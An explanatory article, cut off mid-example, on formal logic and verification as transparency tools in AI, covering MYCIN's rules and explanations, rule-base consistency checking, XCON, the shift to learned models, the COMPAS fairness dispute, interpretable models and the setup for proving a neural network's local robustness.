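# Formal logic and verification as tools for transparency in AI after expert systems

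## What are a rule-based system, a learned model and a formal proof?

Formal verification means proving or disproving that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. The specification is a precise statement, in logic or mathematics, of what the system must or must not do. Engineers have long used such proofs for computer chips, railway signalling and other equipment in which a rare fault can have serious consequences. Researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), both for safety and for transparency. People who build an AI system or are affected by its decisions want to know why it produced a given output and what it would do in untested cases. How hard this is to find out depends greatly on how the system was made.

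A bank could automate its loan decisions with an expert system, a program that draws conclusions by applying hand-written if-then rules to facts. Its credit officers would write down their policy as rules, such as "if the applicant has a high income and low debt, approve", and the program would apply them to each applicant's details. The bank could instead use a learned model, a function whose numerical parameters come from data rather than from a person. A computer would adjust the parameters until the function reproduced the outcomes of past loans well. The bank could trace an expert system's refusal to rules that somebody wrote, but it could trace a learned model's refusal only to arithmetic. Learned models have replaced expert systems in most of AI, and much of the work on formal methods is an attempt to recover some of the transparency that written rules offered.

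### MYCIN

MYCIN is the expert system with the fullest published record. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built it at Stanford University in the 1970s. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* notes that the phrase "expert system" was only just coming into general use at the time. MYCIN advised physicians on severe bacterial infections by listing the organisms likely to be responsible and recommending an antibiotic treatment, often before the laboratory had identified anything. The original version had 200 rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500.

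Every rule has a premise, which is a list of conditions that must all hold, and an action, which is usually a conclusion. Roughly translated into English, Rule 009 is that if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory dye test) and round, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which Shortliffe defines in *Details of the Consultation System* as a number between -1 and +1 expressing the degree of belief in a hypothesis. A value of +1 means the hypothesis is known to be correct, -1 means the evidence has effectively disproved it, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence balances out. Physicians could also attach certainty factors to their own answers, as whole numbers from -10 to 10, partly because people were less likely to read whole numbers as probabilities.

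In Shortliffe's example, a rule concludes with certainty 0.8 that an organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic. The evidence supports these three conditions with 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. MYCIN gave the whole premise the lowest of these values and multiplied it by the rule's certainty, for a result of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If any condition had scored 0.2 or less, the program would have dropped the rule; its builders chose that threshold by trial. If another rule supported the same conclusion with 0.5, MYCIN added that fraction of the remaining distance to 1: 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 - 0.48) = 0.74.

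MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, working back from the question to the facts that would settle it. A consultation began with one "goal rule". Its premise required an organism that needed treatment, and its action was to compile the possible therapies and pick the best. The program did not yet know whether any organism needed treatment, so it tried the rules that could establish this. Their premises contained further unknowns, such as whether the organism was significant, and the program looked up rules for those too. When it had no rules for a fact, such as the site a culture came from, it printed a question for the physician. For laboratory results, it printed the question first and tried the rules only if the physician answered "unknown". If one condition of a rule failed, the program skipped the rule's remaining conditions and the questions they would have required.

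Every question on the screen therefore came from a rule, and the explanation facility grew out of this. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe had added a command for debugging, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group saw that physicians could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, added a second command, HOW, and had the program keep a "history tree" of the consultation. Each node was a goal, with a record of the rules the program tried for it, whether they succeeded and, if not, why they failed.

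*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample session with MYCIN. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It then lists what it has already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) and prints the rest of Rule 037: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moves one level up the tree of rules, to the rule that uses the category to identify the organism, while typing HOW moves down. When the physician types HOW for the oxygen finding, MYCIN cites Rule 027 and its certainty factors. For the gram stain, which the physician had entered, it prints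 "You said so" and the number of the question.

The program produced the English from templates. Its rules were built from about 60 basic functions, and each function had a sentence with blanks for the program to fill in. The rule on the screen was therefore a translation of the rule that had run, rather than a later reconstruction, and a physician who disagreed with it could name the exact line to change.

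*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested whether MYCIN's readable rules also gave good advice. An earlier trial had been hard to interpret because the assessors knew which advice came from the program and disagreed among themselves. The 1979 trial was blinded. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. Each case was given ten prescriptions, one each from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, plus the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and uniform format, without knowing that some came from a computer.

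| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings in 80, and Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the main limitation. The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists on hard cases of one disease, working from written summaries. Nobody rated MYCIN's explanations, and the program never went into routine clinical use.

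### Checking rules with logic

A person can read each rule in a system, find each one sensible, and still miss what the rules do together. Logic helps reveal these combined effects, as a rule base for loans with only two rules can show. Rule 1 approves anyone with a high income and low debt. Rule 2 refuses anyone with a recent default (failure to repay).

Let H stand for "the applicant has a high income", L for "low debt", D for "a recent default" and A for "the bank approves". Each letter is a variable that is either true or false. A formula combines such variables with *and* (∧), *or* (∨), *not* (¬) and *if-then* (→). The two rules become:

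- Rule 1: (H ∧ L) → A
- Rule 2: D → ¬A

An if-then formula is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. A set of formulas entails another formula if every assignment that makes the whole set true also makes that formula true. Most automated proof relies on the fact that P entails Q exactly when "P and not Q" is unsatisfiable. A program can therefore prove that Q follows from P by searching for a counterexample and establishing that none exists.

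A solver is a program that carries out this search. It decides whether any assignment makes a formula true and, if so, returns one. To look for a conflict in the loan rules, we give the solver the two premises together, H ∧ L ∧ D. It returns "satisfiable", with H, L and D all true. So an applicant can have a high income, low debt and a recent default, in which case Rule 1 approves the application and Rule 2 refuses it.

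If we add that applicant's details to the two rules, the solver returns "unsatisfiable". H and L are true, so A is true by Rule 1. D is true, so A is false by Rule 2. A cannot be both, so no assignment satisfies the whole set. This argument is a small formal proof, a sequence of statements in which each is either an assumption or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of inference. A machine can check every step without any information about loans. The proof shows that the two rules entail ¬(H ∧ L ∧ D), which means that people with a high income and low debt never have a recent default, a claim no credit officer intended to make.

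The formula to submit when checking for gaps is ¬(H ∧ L) ∧ ¬D, which is true when neither premise holds. It is also satisfiable, for example by an applicant with high income, high debt and no default. Three yes-or-no facts give only eight kinds of applicant, so all of them can be listed.

| High income | Low debt | Recent default | Outcome under the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve and refuse (conflict) |
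| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | no | no rule applies |
| no | yes | no | no rule applies |
| no | no | no | no rule applies |

The bank can repair the rules by adding "and no recent default" to Rule 1 and writing a third rule that sends everyone in the last three rows to a credit officer. It can also state the specification that each applicant falls under exactly one rule. The solver then searches the repaired rules for an applicant to whom two rules apply and for one to whom none applies. Both searches return "unsatisfiable", which proves the specification.

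With eight rows, the solver's only advantage over the table is speed. It becomes more useful as variables are added, because each new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of rows, and more useful still with quantities that can take any value in a range. If "high income" means an income of at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "low debt" means at most 0.3, there are infinitely many possible applicants, so no table can list them all. SAT ("satisfiability") solvers handle only true/false variables, while SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers also handle arithmetic. For the original pair of rules, an SMT solver could return a specific applicant who triggers the conflict, with income 0.7, debt 0.1 and a recent default.

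A verdict of "proved" is only as reliable as the verifier, the program that issues it. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier settles every question, given enough time. A program that tries a thousand made-up applicants and reports "proved" if none of them violates the property is unsound, because an applicant it didn't try might be an exception. A program that answers "don't know" to everything is sound but useless. Many practical tools give up some completeness for speed. Even a sound verifier can't show that the specification itself is right. *Expert System Verification and Validation* repeats a maxim from 1987 that "verification means building the system right". Whether a bank ought to refuse everyone with a recent default is a separate question that the solver can't answer.

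Researchers were checking rule bases mechanically by the early 1980s. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a checker for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental cancer treatments. ("Completeness" here means that no rule is missing, and is unrelated to complete verifiers.) Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe went beyond test cases because even hundreds of trial runs can rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of errors. ONCOCIN suited the purpose because its facts were either true or false, without certainty factors.

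The later book version, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describes the procedure. The checker grouped the rules that draw conclusions about the same quantity in the same context. For each group, it built a table of every combination of values for the conditions in those rules, like the loan table above. It then marked four kinds of problem. Two rules conflict if they apply in the same situation with different results, and they are redundant if the results are the same. One rule subsumes another if it reaches the same result under fewer conditions. An empty row means a rule is missing. In a worked example on the dose of one drug, three conditions gave eight combinations. The checker found one conflict, one redundant pair and two combinations without any rule. For the empty rows, it drafted a rule in English and left the dose blank for the expert to supply.

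The checker's results needed judgement, since only conflicts are certain to be errors. Some empty rows describe impossible patients, such as pregnant men, and an expert has to dismiss them. Redundant rules do no harm in ONCOCIN until someone edits one and forgets the other. In a system with certainty factors, they count the same evidence twice, so two copies of a rule with certainty 0.8 would yield 0.96. The checker still found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and the conflicts it found usually came from rules that somebody had filed under the wrong context. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* presented a program for another expert-system framework in 1985 that also checked for circular rules and conditions that can never be reached.

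### What the rules left out

A rule base can pass all these checks and still not give its user a reason. William Clancey found this when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he recounts that he had expected the explanation facility to do most of the teaching and was surprised by how little it could help a student.

One of Clancey's examples is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule is correct because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, which people do not want, but the program contained none of this reasoning. The WHY command could only print the rule, and asking WHY again printed the next rule up. Clancey adds that physicians who follow such rules often cannot justify them either, or do so slowly and tentatively, because the intermediate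 steps are the same for every patient and an expert does not need to go through them.

The printed rules could also mislead readers. Some include the condition that the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age is there to spare the physician from being asked whether a child is an alcoholic, but a reader might well take it for medical evidence. MYCIN also tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in, so sometimes the only reason it asked one question before another was that someone had entered the rule for it first.

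One remedy is to rewrite the rules as full causal arguments. Clancey wrote a program that restated the 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Alcoholism, for example, appeared as something that lets organisms from the mouth into the lungs and weakens the body's defences. But he doubted that a diagnosis should proceed through such steps, because a physician usually cannot observe them and infers them afterwards from the diagnosis. The rules that reach an answer quickly may have to differ from those that teach the subject. Years later Clancey recalled that he had labelled his printout of the rule base "What Mycin Knows", and said that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

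MYCIN was transparent in a limited sense. Its trace recorded exactly how the program had reached its conclusion, but it left out the medical grounds for each rule, which were known to the people who had written it. With a learned model, there may be no one who can explain such grounds.

### The loan network

A learned model begins as a formula with adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the formula on past cases, measures how far the outputs are from the known outcomes, shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. People choose the data and the shape of the formula, but training sets the final numbers, without a credit officer having to state a rule.

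In a neural network, the most widely used kind of learned model, the formula consists of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In many networks that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(0.6) = 0.6 and ReLU(-0.3) = 0. If the function's graph were a straight line, any stack of neurons would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

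The loan network is an invented example with two neurons of this kind. It has three inputs: income x1 and debt x2, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and g, which is 0 or 1 according to which of two groups of people the applicant belongs to. The network computes

- h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2 - 0.2g)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2 - 0.5)
- s = h1 - h2

and the bank approves the loan if the score s exceeds 0.2. The weights are round numbers for the sake of easy arithmetic, where training would have produced something like 0.1973.

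An applicant in group 0 has income 0.8 and debt 0.2. The first neuron gives ReLU(0.8 - 0.2 - 0) = 0.6. The second gives ReLU(0.8 - 0.2 - 0.5) = 0.1. The score is 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5, which exceeds 0.2, so the bank approves the loan.

This arithmetic is as exact a trace as anything that HOW produced, and a patient reader can even work out what the neurons do. For people in group 0, h1 measures the amount by which income exceeds debt, and h2 stays at zero until that gap passes 0.5, then cancels any further gain, so the score never rises above 0.5. But nobody wrote this cap as a rule. A reader has to infer it from the weights, and a network with millions of neurons gives no comparable place to start.

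A written specification does not depend on such a reading. The bank might require that everyone in group 0 with an income of at least 0.8 and a debt of at most 0.2 gets a loan. The calculation above checks this for one of infinitely many possible applicants. To check it for all of them, a verifier has to treat the weighted sums and the two ReLUs as formulas and search for an applicant who meets the conditions but whom the network refuses.

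## Why did statistical learning replace expert systems, and what opacity and bias came with it?

Companies began buying expert systems in large numbers in the early 1980s, and within a decade the market had collapsed. The collapse came from the costs of the systems themselves, starting with the cost of obtaining the rules. Learned models did not cause it, since neural networks were still a marginal technique at the time.

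A specialist called a knowledge engineer interviewed the expert, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. But experts leave out the steps they no longer have to think about, as Clancey had found with MYCIN, and the engineer had to draw these out one interview at a time. Engineers called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

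An expert system had no knowledge outside its subject. The AI researcher Doug Lenat often gave the example of a program that approved a car loan for a teenager who claimed to have spent twenty years in the same job. The program had no rule comparing length of employment with age, because a credit officer would notice the problem without one. Researchers call such systems brittle because they work well on the cases their designers had in mind and fail badly just beyond them.

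Lenat tried to solve this by writing down common sense as well. He started a project called Cyc in 1983 and estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. According to Communications of the ACM, Cyc now has 30 million rules, but Lenat's larger vision never materialised, possibly because nobody could keep so much knowledge consistent.

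### XCON

The most widely publicised commercial expert system was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check orders for its VAX computers. Customers chose from a long list of components, and some orders combined incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical editors corrected the orders by hand, and several attempts to automate this with conventional programs had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a rule-based program that completed each order and worked out where every part should go in the cabinets. It worked forwards, adding to a partial layout whenever a rule's conditions matched, whereas MYCIN worked backwards from a question.

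Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and that it saved $25 million a year. DEC claimed that XCON and a related program saved more than $40 million a year.

Keeping the rules up to date was much harder. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's 1984 account from inside DEC, gives the first delivered version about 750 rules, although other histories give 480. The DEC engineers who took it over had little experience of AI, and none of them knew the programming language the system was written in. They needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course for such staff, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

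XCON had 2,500 rules by 1984. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that it had 6,200 by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about a dozen rules every working day. Most of the changes were needed because new products, such as disk drives and cabinets, brought new constraints.

To edit a rule, engineers had to know how it interacted with thousands of others. When several rules matched at once, the system chose between them using built-in preferences, such as favouring the more specific rule, that were not written in any rule. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) describes XCON's maintenance as a "nightmare" and attributes much of the difficulty to rules that did not specify their function in the system, so that engineers struggled to understand them or change them safely. DEC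 designed a new rule language, RIME, to make the structure clearer, but it still had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems in 1989.

Some of this trouble came from the way XCON was written. AT&T built a similar program, PROSE, for telephone equipment, and some of its products changed almost as fast as DEC's. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) explain how they replaced most of the rules with descriptions of each product and its limits. The software flagged many contradictions as soon as an engineer entered them. Product experts could follow the descriptions with a little help, and updates became easier. This is the builders' own assessment, without a measured comparison, but it suggests that a better notation could make written knowledge much easier to maintain. AT&T still needed people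 who knew the products and could write that knowledge down.

### The market collapse

Few companies could afford a staff like DEC's. Many had bought expert-system software to save on scarce experts, then found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. Communications of the ACM contrasts this with relational databases, which also began as ambitious university and industrial research and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time. Databases became standard in almost every large company, while most buyers of expert systems never developed the skills to use them.

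Other parts of the industry failed for separate reasons. Several firms sold workstations designed to run LISP, the language of much AI research, but that market collapsed in 1987 because cheaper general-purpose workstations could now do the same work. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had promised Congress military applications from its AI programme, but at the end of 1987 it abandoned the programme's best-known test case, a self-driving land vehicle.

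Researchers call the ensuing slump an "AI winter", a phrase already in use in 1984, when speakers at the field's main American conference warned that expectations were too high. Many histories count it as the second, after a lean period in the 1970s, but an article in Communications of the ACM disputes this count because the research community kept growing through that decade. The decline in the late 1980s is clearer. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after peaking in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Companies kept automating decisions with written rules but now called the practice "business logic".

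### From certainty to probability

Expert systems also handled uncertainty poorly. MYCIN's physicians could say how strongly they believed a rule, but a certainty factor of 0.8 had no defined relation to how often the conclusion was true. In the 1980s Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks, an alternative based on probability theory. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable.

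A bank could use a Bayesian network to estimate the risk that a borrower will default. Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers default. Of those 100, 60 missed a payment in their first year, as did 90 of the 900 who repaid, so a borrower who has missed a payment has a 60 in 150 chance of defaulting, or 40%. If the bank charges a late fee after every missed payment, an expert system with one rule about missed payments and another about late fees would count the same event twice. In the Bayesian network, an arrow runs from the missed payment to the fee. Once the bank knows about the missed payment, learning about the fee leaves the risk at 40%.

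A bounced cheque could be new evidence. Suppose half of defaulters and a fifth of other borrowers have one, whether or not they missed a payment. Of the 150 people who missed a payment, 30 defaulters and 18 others will also have a bounced cheque, so the risk of default rises to 30 in 48, or 62.5%. The bank can estimate all these figures from its records, and it can explain the result because each variable has a name and each arrow stands for a relationship that an expert can question.

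Fred Jelinek's group at IBM went further and largely stopped asking experts. Speech recognition was hard to do with written rules because words like "loan" and "lone" sound the same and only context separates them. The group trained a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that combined the recorded sounds with the probability that one word follows another. "Loan" is far more likely than "lone" after "bank", so the model could select "loan" without a definition of either word.

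The group needed a great deal of text to estimate such probabilities. Its largest source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. Communications of the ACM reports that statistical methods had displaced hand-written grammar rules in mainstream language research by about 1992. These methods used data and computing time, which were both becoming cheaper, in place of the knowledge engineer's interviews.

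### The return of neural networks

Researchers had built simple neural networks in the 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of adjustable weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Additional layers removed the limitation but made training harder, because an error in the output could come from many different weights. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution called backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how much a small change to each weight would alter the error.

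In the loan network, when an applicant in group 0 has an income that exceeds their debt by 0.3, the first neuron outputs 0.3 and the second outputs zero. Adding 0.01 to the sum inside the first neuron raises the score by 0.01, while the same change to the second has no effect. If the score was too low and the applicant went on to repay, training would adjust only the first neuron. For an applicant with a gap of 0.6, both neurons are active, so training would raise the first and lower the second. The same calculation works for millions of weights, and nobody has to decide what any of them should mean.

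Bell Labs trained networks on handwritten digits from the United States Postal Service, and by 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines used the technology. The wider breakthrough came in 2012 in ImageNet, a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters, trained on 1.2 million labelled images. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. The network learned its visual features from the photographs, whereas most rival programs relied on features that engineers had designed, such as particular arrangements of edges.

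Each stage of this change reduced how much knowledge people had to write down and how much they could read afterwards. In a Bayesian network, an expert can still name the variables and justify the arrows. The weights of a large neural network have no documented connection to particular pieces of knowledge, so a command like MYCIN's WHY would have nothing to print.

### Kinds of opacity

Factors that have little to do with neural networks can also prevent people from finding out why a system produced an output. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret to protect its profits, prevent people from gaming the system, or avoid scrutiny. The code may be open to inspection, but most people cannot read it. Or the model may combine so many variables in such an unfamiliar way that even its programmers cannot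 follow how it produces an output.

Disclosure, or an independent auditor with access to the code, can deal with secrecy. Training deals with technical illiteracy, as it eventually did for the DEC engineers who could not read XCON's language. Neither would be enough for the third kind of opacity, which Burrell describes as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. One of her examples is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining why a figure is an 8 might mention two closed loops, one above the other. The network's hidden neurons do not divide the task into loops and strokes, and a picture of what each neuron responds to looks like a meaningless pattern of light and dark patches.

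A formal proof about a network addresses her third kind of opacity, since nobody has to interpret the neurons. But whoever writes the proof usually needs the weights, so a company can prevent the attempt by keeping them secret.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a set of risk scores that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, became the best-known case of both secrecy and alleged bias. One of the scores, from 1 to 10, estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, did not publish the formula. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, argued that this denied him a fair sentence because he could not challenge the score's accuracy. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld his sentence but required that judges receive written warnings about the score's limitations.

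That year the investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. In its published counts, ProPublica treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk". In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that the errors differed by race.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
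|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders labelled lower risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those labelled higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two percentages. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher-risk (805 of 1,795, against 349 of 1,488). Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have been labelled lower-risk.

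Northpointe's researchers based their reply on the last row. *COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016) argued that a judge sees only the score and does not know who will reoffend, so what matters is whether a score means the same thing for everyone. This is a form of calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. By that standard, the label was about equally reliable for both groups, and slightly more likely to be right about black defendants.

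The two sides agreed on the counts but disagreed about whose position should define fairness. Calibration matters to a judge deciding how far to trust a label, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the false-alarm rate, the chance of being wrongly labelled. Several researchers soon proved that an imperfect score cannot satisfy both standards when groups reoffend at different rates, as they did in these data (51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants).

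The dispute also shows how bias can enter a model before anyone chooses a standard. The data record new charges rather than crimes, so if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will acquire more charges for the same behaviour. A model trained on these labels will overestimate those residents' risk, and a calibration test that uses the same labels will not reveal the problem.

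The choice of cases can also distort the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders with less than two years of records, while dropping comparable people who had not reoffended. This mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. It had little effect on the error rates ProPublica emphasised, but it inflated the percentages in the last row, which Northpointe relied on. A bank faces a similar problem when it trains a model on past loans, because it has no repayment records for the people it refused.

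Removing a sensitive variable does not necessarily remove its influence. None of the 137 items on the COMPAS questionnaire is about race, but they include whether a parent has ever been in prison and how many of the defendant's friends use illegal drugs. Where the answers differ between racial groups, they can act as proxies for race. In the loan network, the use of group membership is at least visible. An applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.3 scores 0.3 in group 0 and gets a loan, but scores 0.1 in group 1 and does not. If the bank replaced g with a postcode, training could recover much of the same difference from where applicants lived.

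### Readable rules that discriminated

Written rules do not prevent this. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, a dean at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied how staff chose which applicants to interview and wrote a program to score application forms the same way. He adjusted it until its grades closely matched the panel's, with a reported correlation of 90–95%. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

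The application form did not ask about race, so the program used applicants' names and places of birth. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality investigated the school and found that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex, according to Lowry and Macpherson (1988) in *A Blot on the Profession*. *Untold History of AI* (Schwartz, 2019) reports that a non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points and that women lost three points on average.

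Anyone with access to the program could have found these deductions, but they stayed in use until two doctors at the school, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, raised the matter with the commission in 1986. The written scoring was unusually clear evidence, since investigators can normally only infer a panel's prejudice from its decisions. The program reproduced the bias of the staff whose decisions Franglen had copied, much as a learned model reproduces the bias in its labels. Lowry and Macpherson point out that it introduced no new bias.

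XCON also complicates the comparison, because its rules were all in writing, yet DEC's engineers found it increasingly hard to predict what would happen if they changed one. A system's readability depends on its size and organisation as well as on the language of its parts. Rules made both systems easier to inspect, but somebody still had to inspect the one at St George's, and nobody at DEC could understand the whole of XCON.

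### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Some learned models are readable, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts, hospitals and banks should use these instead of trying to explain opaque ones. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) criticises tools such as LIME and SHAP, which explain a model by summarising its behaviour from the outside. An explanation that always agreed with the model would be equivalent to it, so the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user may not know which.

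Rudin also rejects the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. Her main example is CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of rules for a dataset. For the Broward County data, it produced a list that predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences, and no arrest for everyone else. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, obtained a similar result with a simple formula that uses only age and the number of previous convictions. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

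Her explanation is that many models often fit a dataset almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. This is most plausible for data like court or credit records, where every column has a clear meaning and much of the outcome is unpredictable.

Pneumonia research from the 1990s gives a practical reason to look for a simple model. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma had done better because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, since it had probably learned the same pattern along with others that they could not see. *Intelligible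 Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) later presented a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. It matched the accuracy of leading opaque methods on these data, and doctors could see the asthma effect and remove it.

The statistician Leo Breiman had taken the opposite view in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), arguing that the most accurate predictors are usually complex and that researchers should put accuracy first. Later evidence supports each view on different kinds of data. Simple models often do as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful features. But nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises photographs or translates text as well as a neural network, because a single pixel or letter means very little by itself.

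Rudin's group has tried to extend its approach to images with a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as a wing or beak, with parts of training images. A reader can see which parts the network matched. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that ordinary image compression, barely visible to a person, could change which parts the network treated as similar. The matched pictures looked like an explanation, but the network was not comparing them as a person would.

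Zachary Lipton objects more generally in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Even a simple model may not help its users catch mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked thousands of people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple formula with two features were better at predicting what the model would do. But when the model made a large error on an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were less likely to correct it than those who saw only its answer, apparently because the extra detail distracted them.

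## How is a property of a neural network proved?

In the loan network, an applicant in group 0 with income 0.8 and debt 0.2 scores 0.5 and gets a loan. The figures on the form might be slightly wrong, so the bank may want to know whether an error of up to 0.1 in either figure could change the decision. This question covers every income from 0.7 to 0.9 and every debt from 0.1 to 0.3. If the decision is the same for all of these inputs, the network has local robustness at that applicant's input, which means its decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of it.

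A verifier handles this much as the solver handled the two conflicting loan rules, by looking for a counterexample. The bank states the set of inputs and the output it requires, here a score above 0.2. The verifier negates the requirement, writes the network as a set of constraints, and searches for values that satisfy everything at once:

- inputs: 0.7 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.9 and 0.1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.3
- network: h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2 - 0.5), s = h1 - h2
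- negated requirement: s ≤ 0.2

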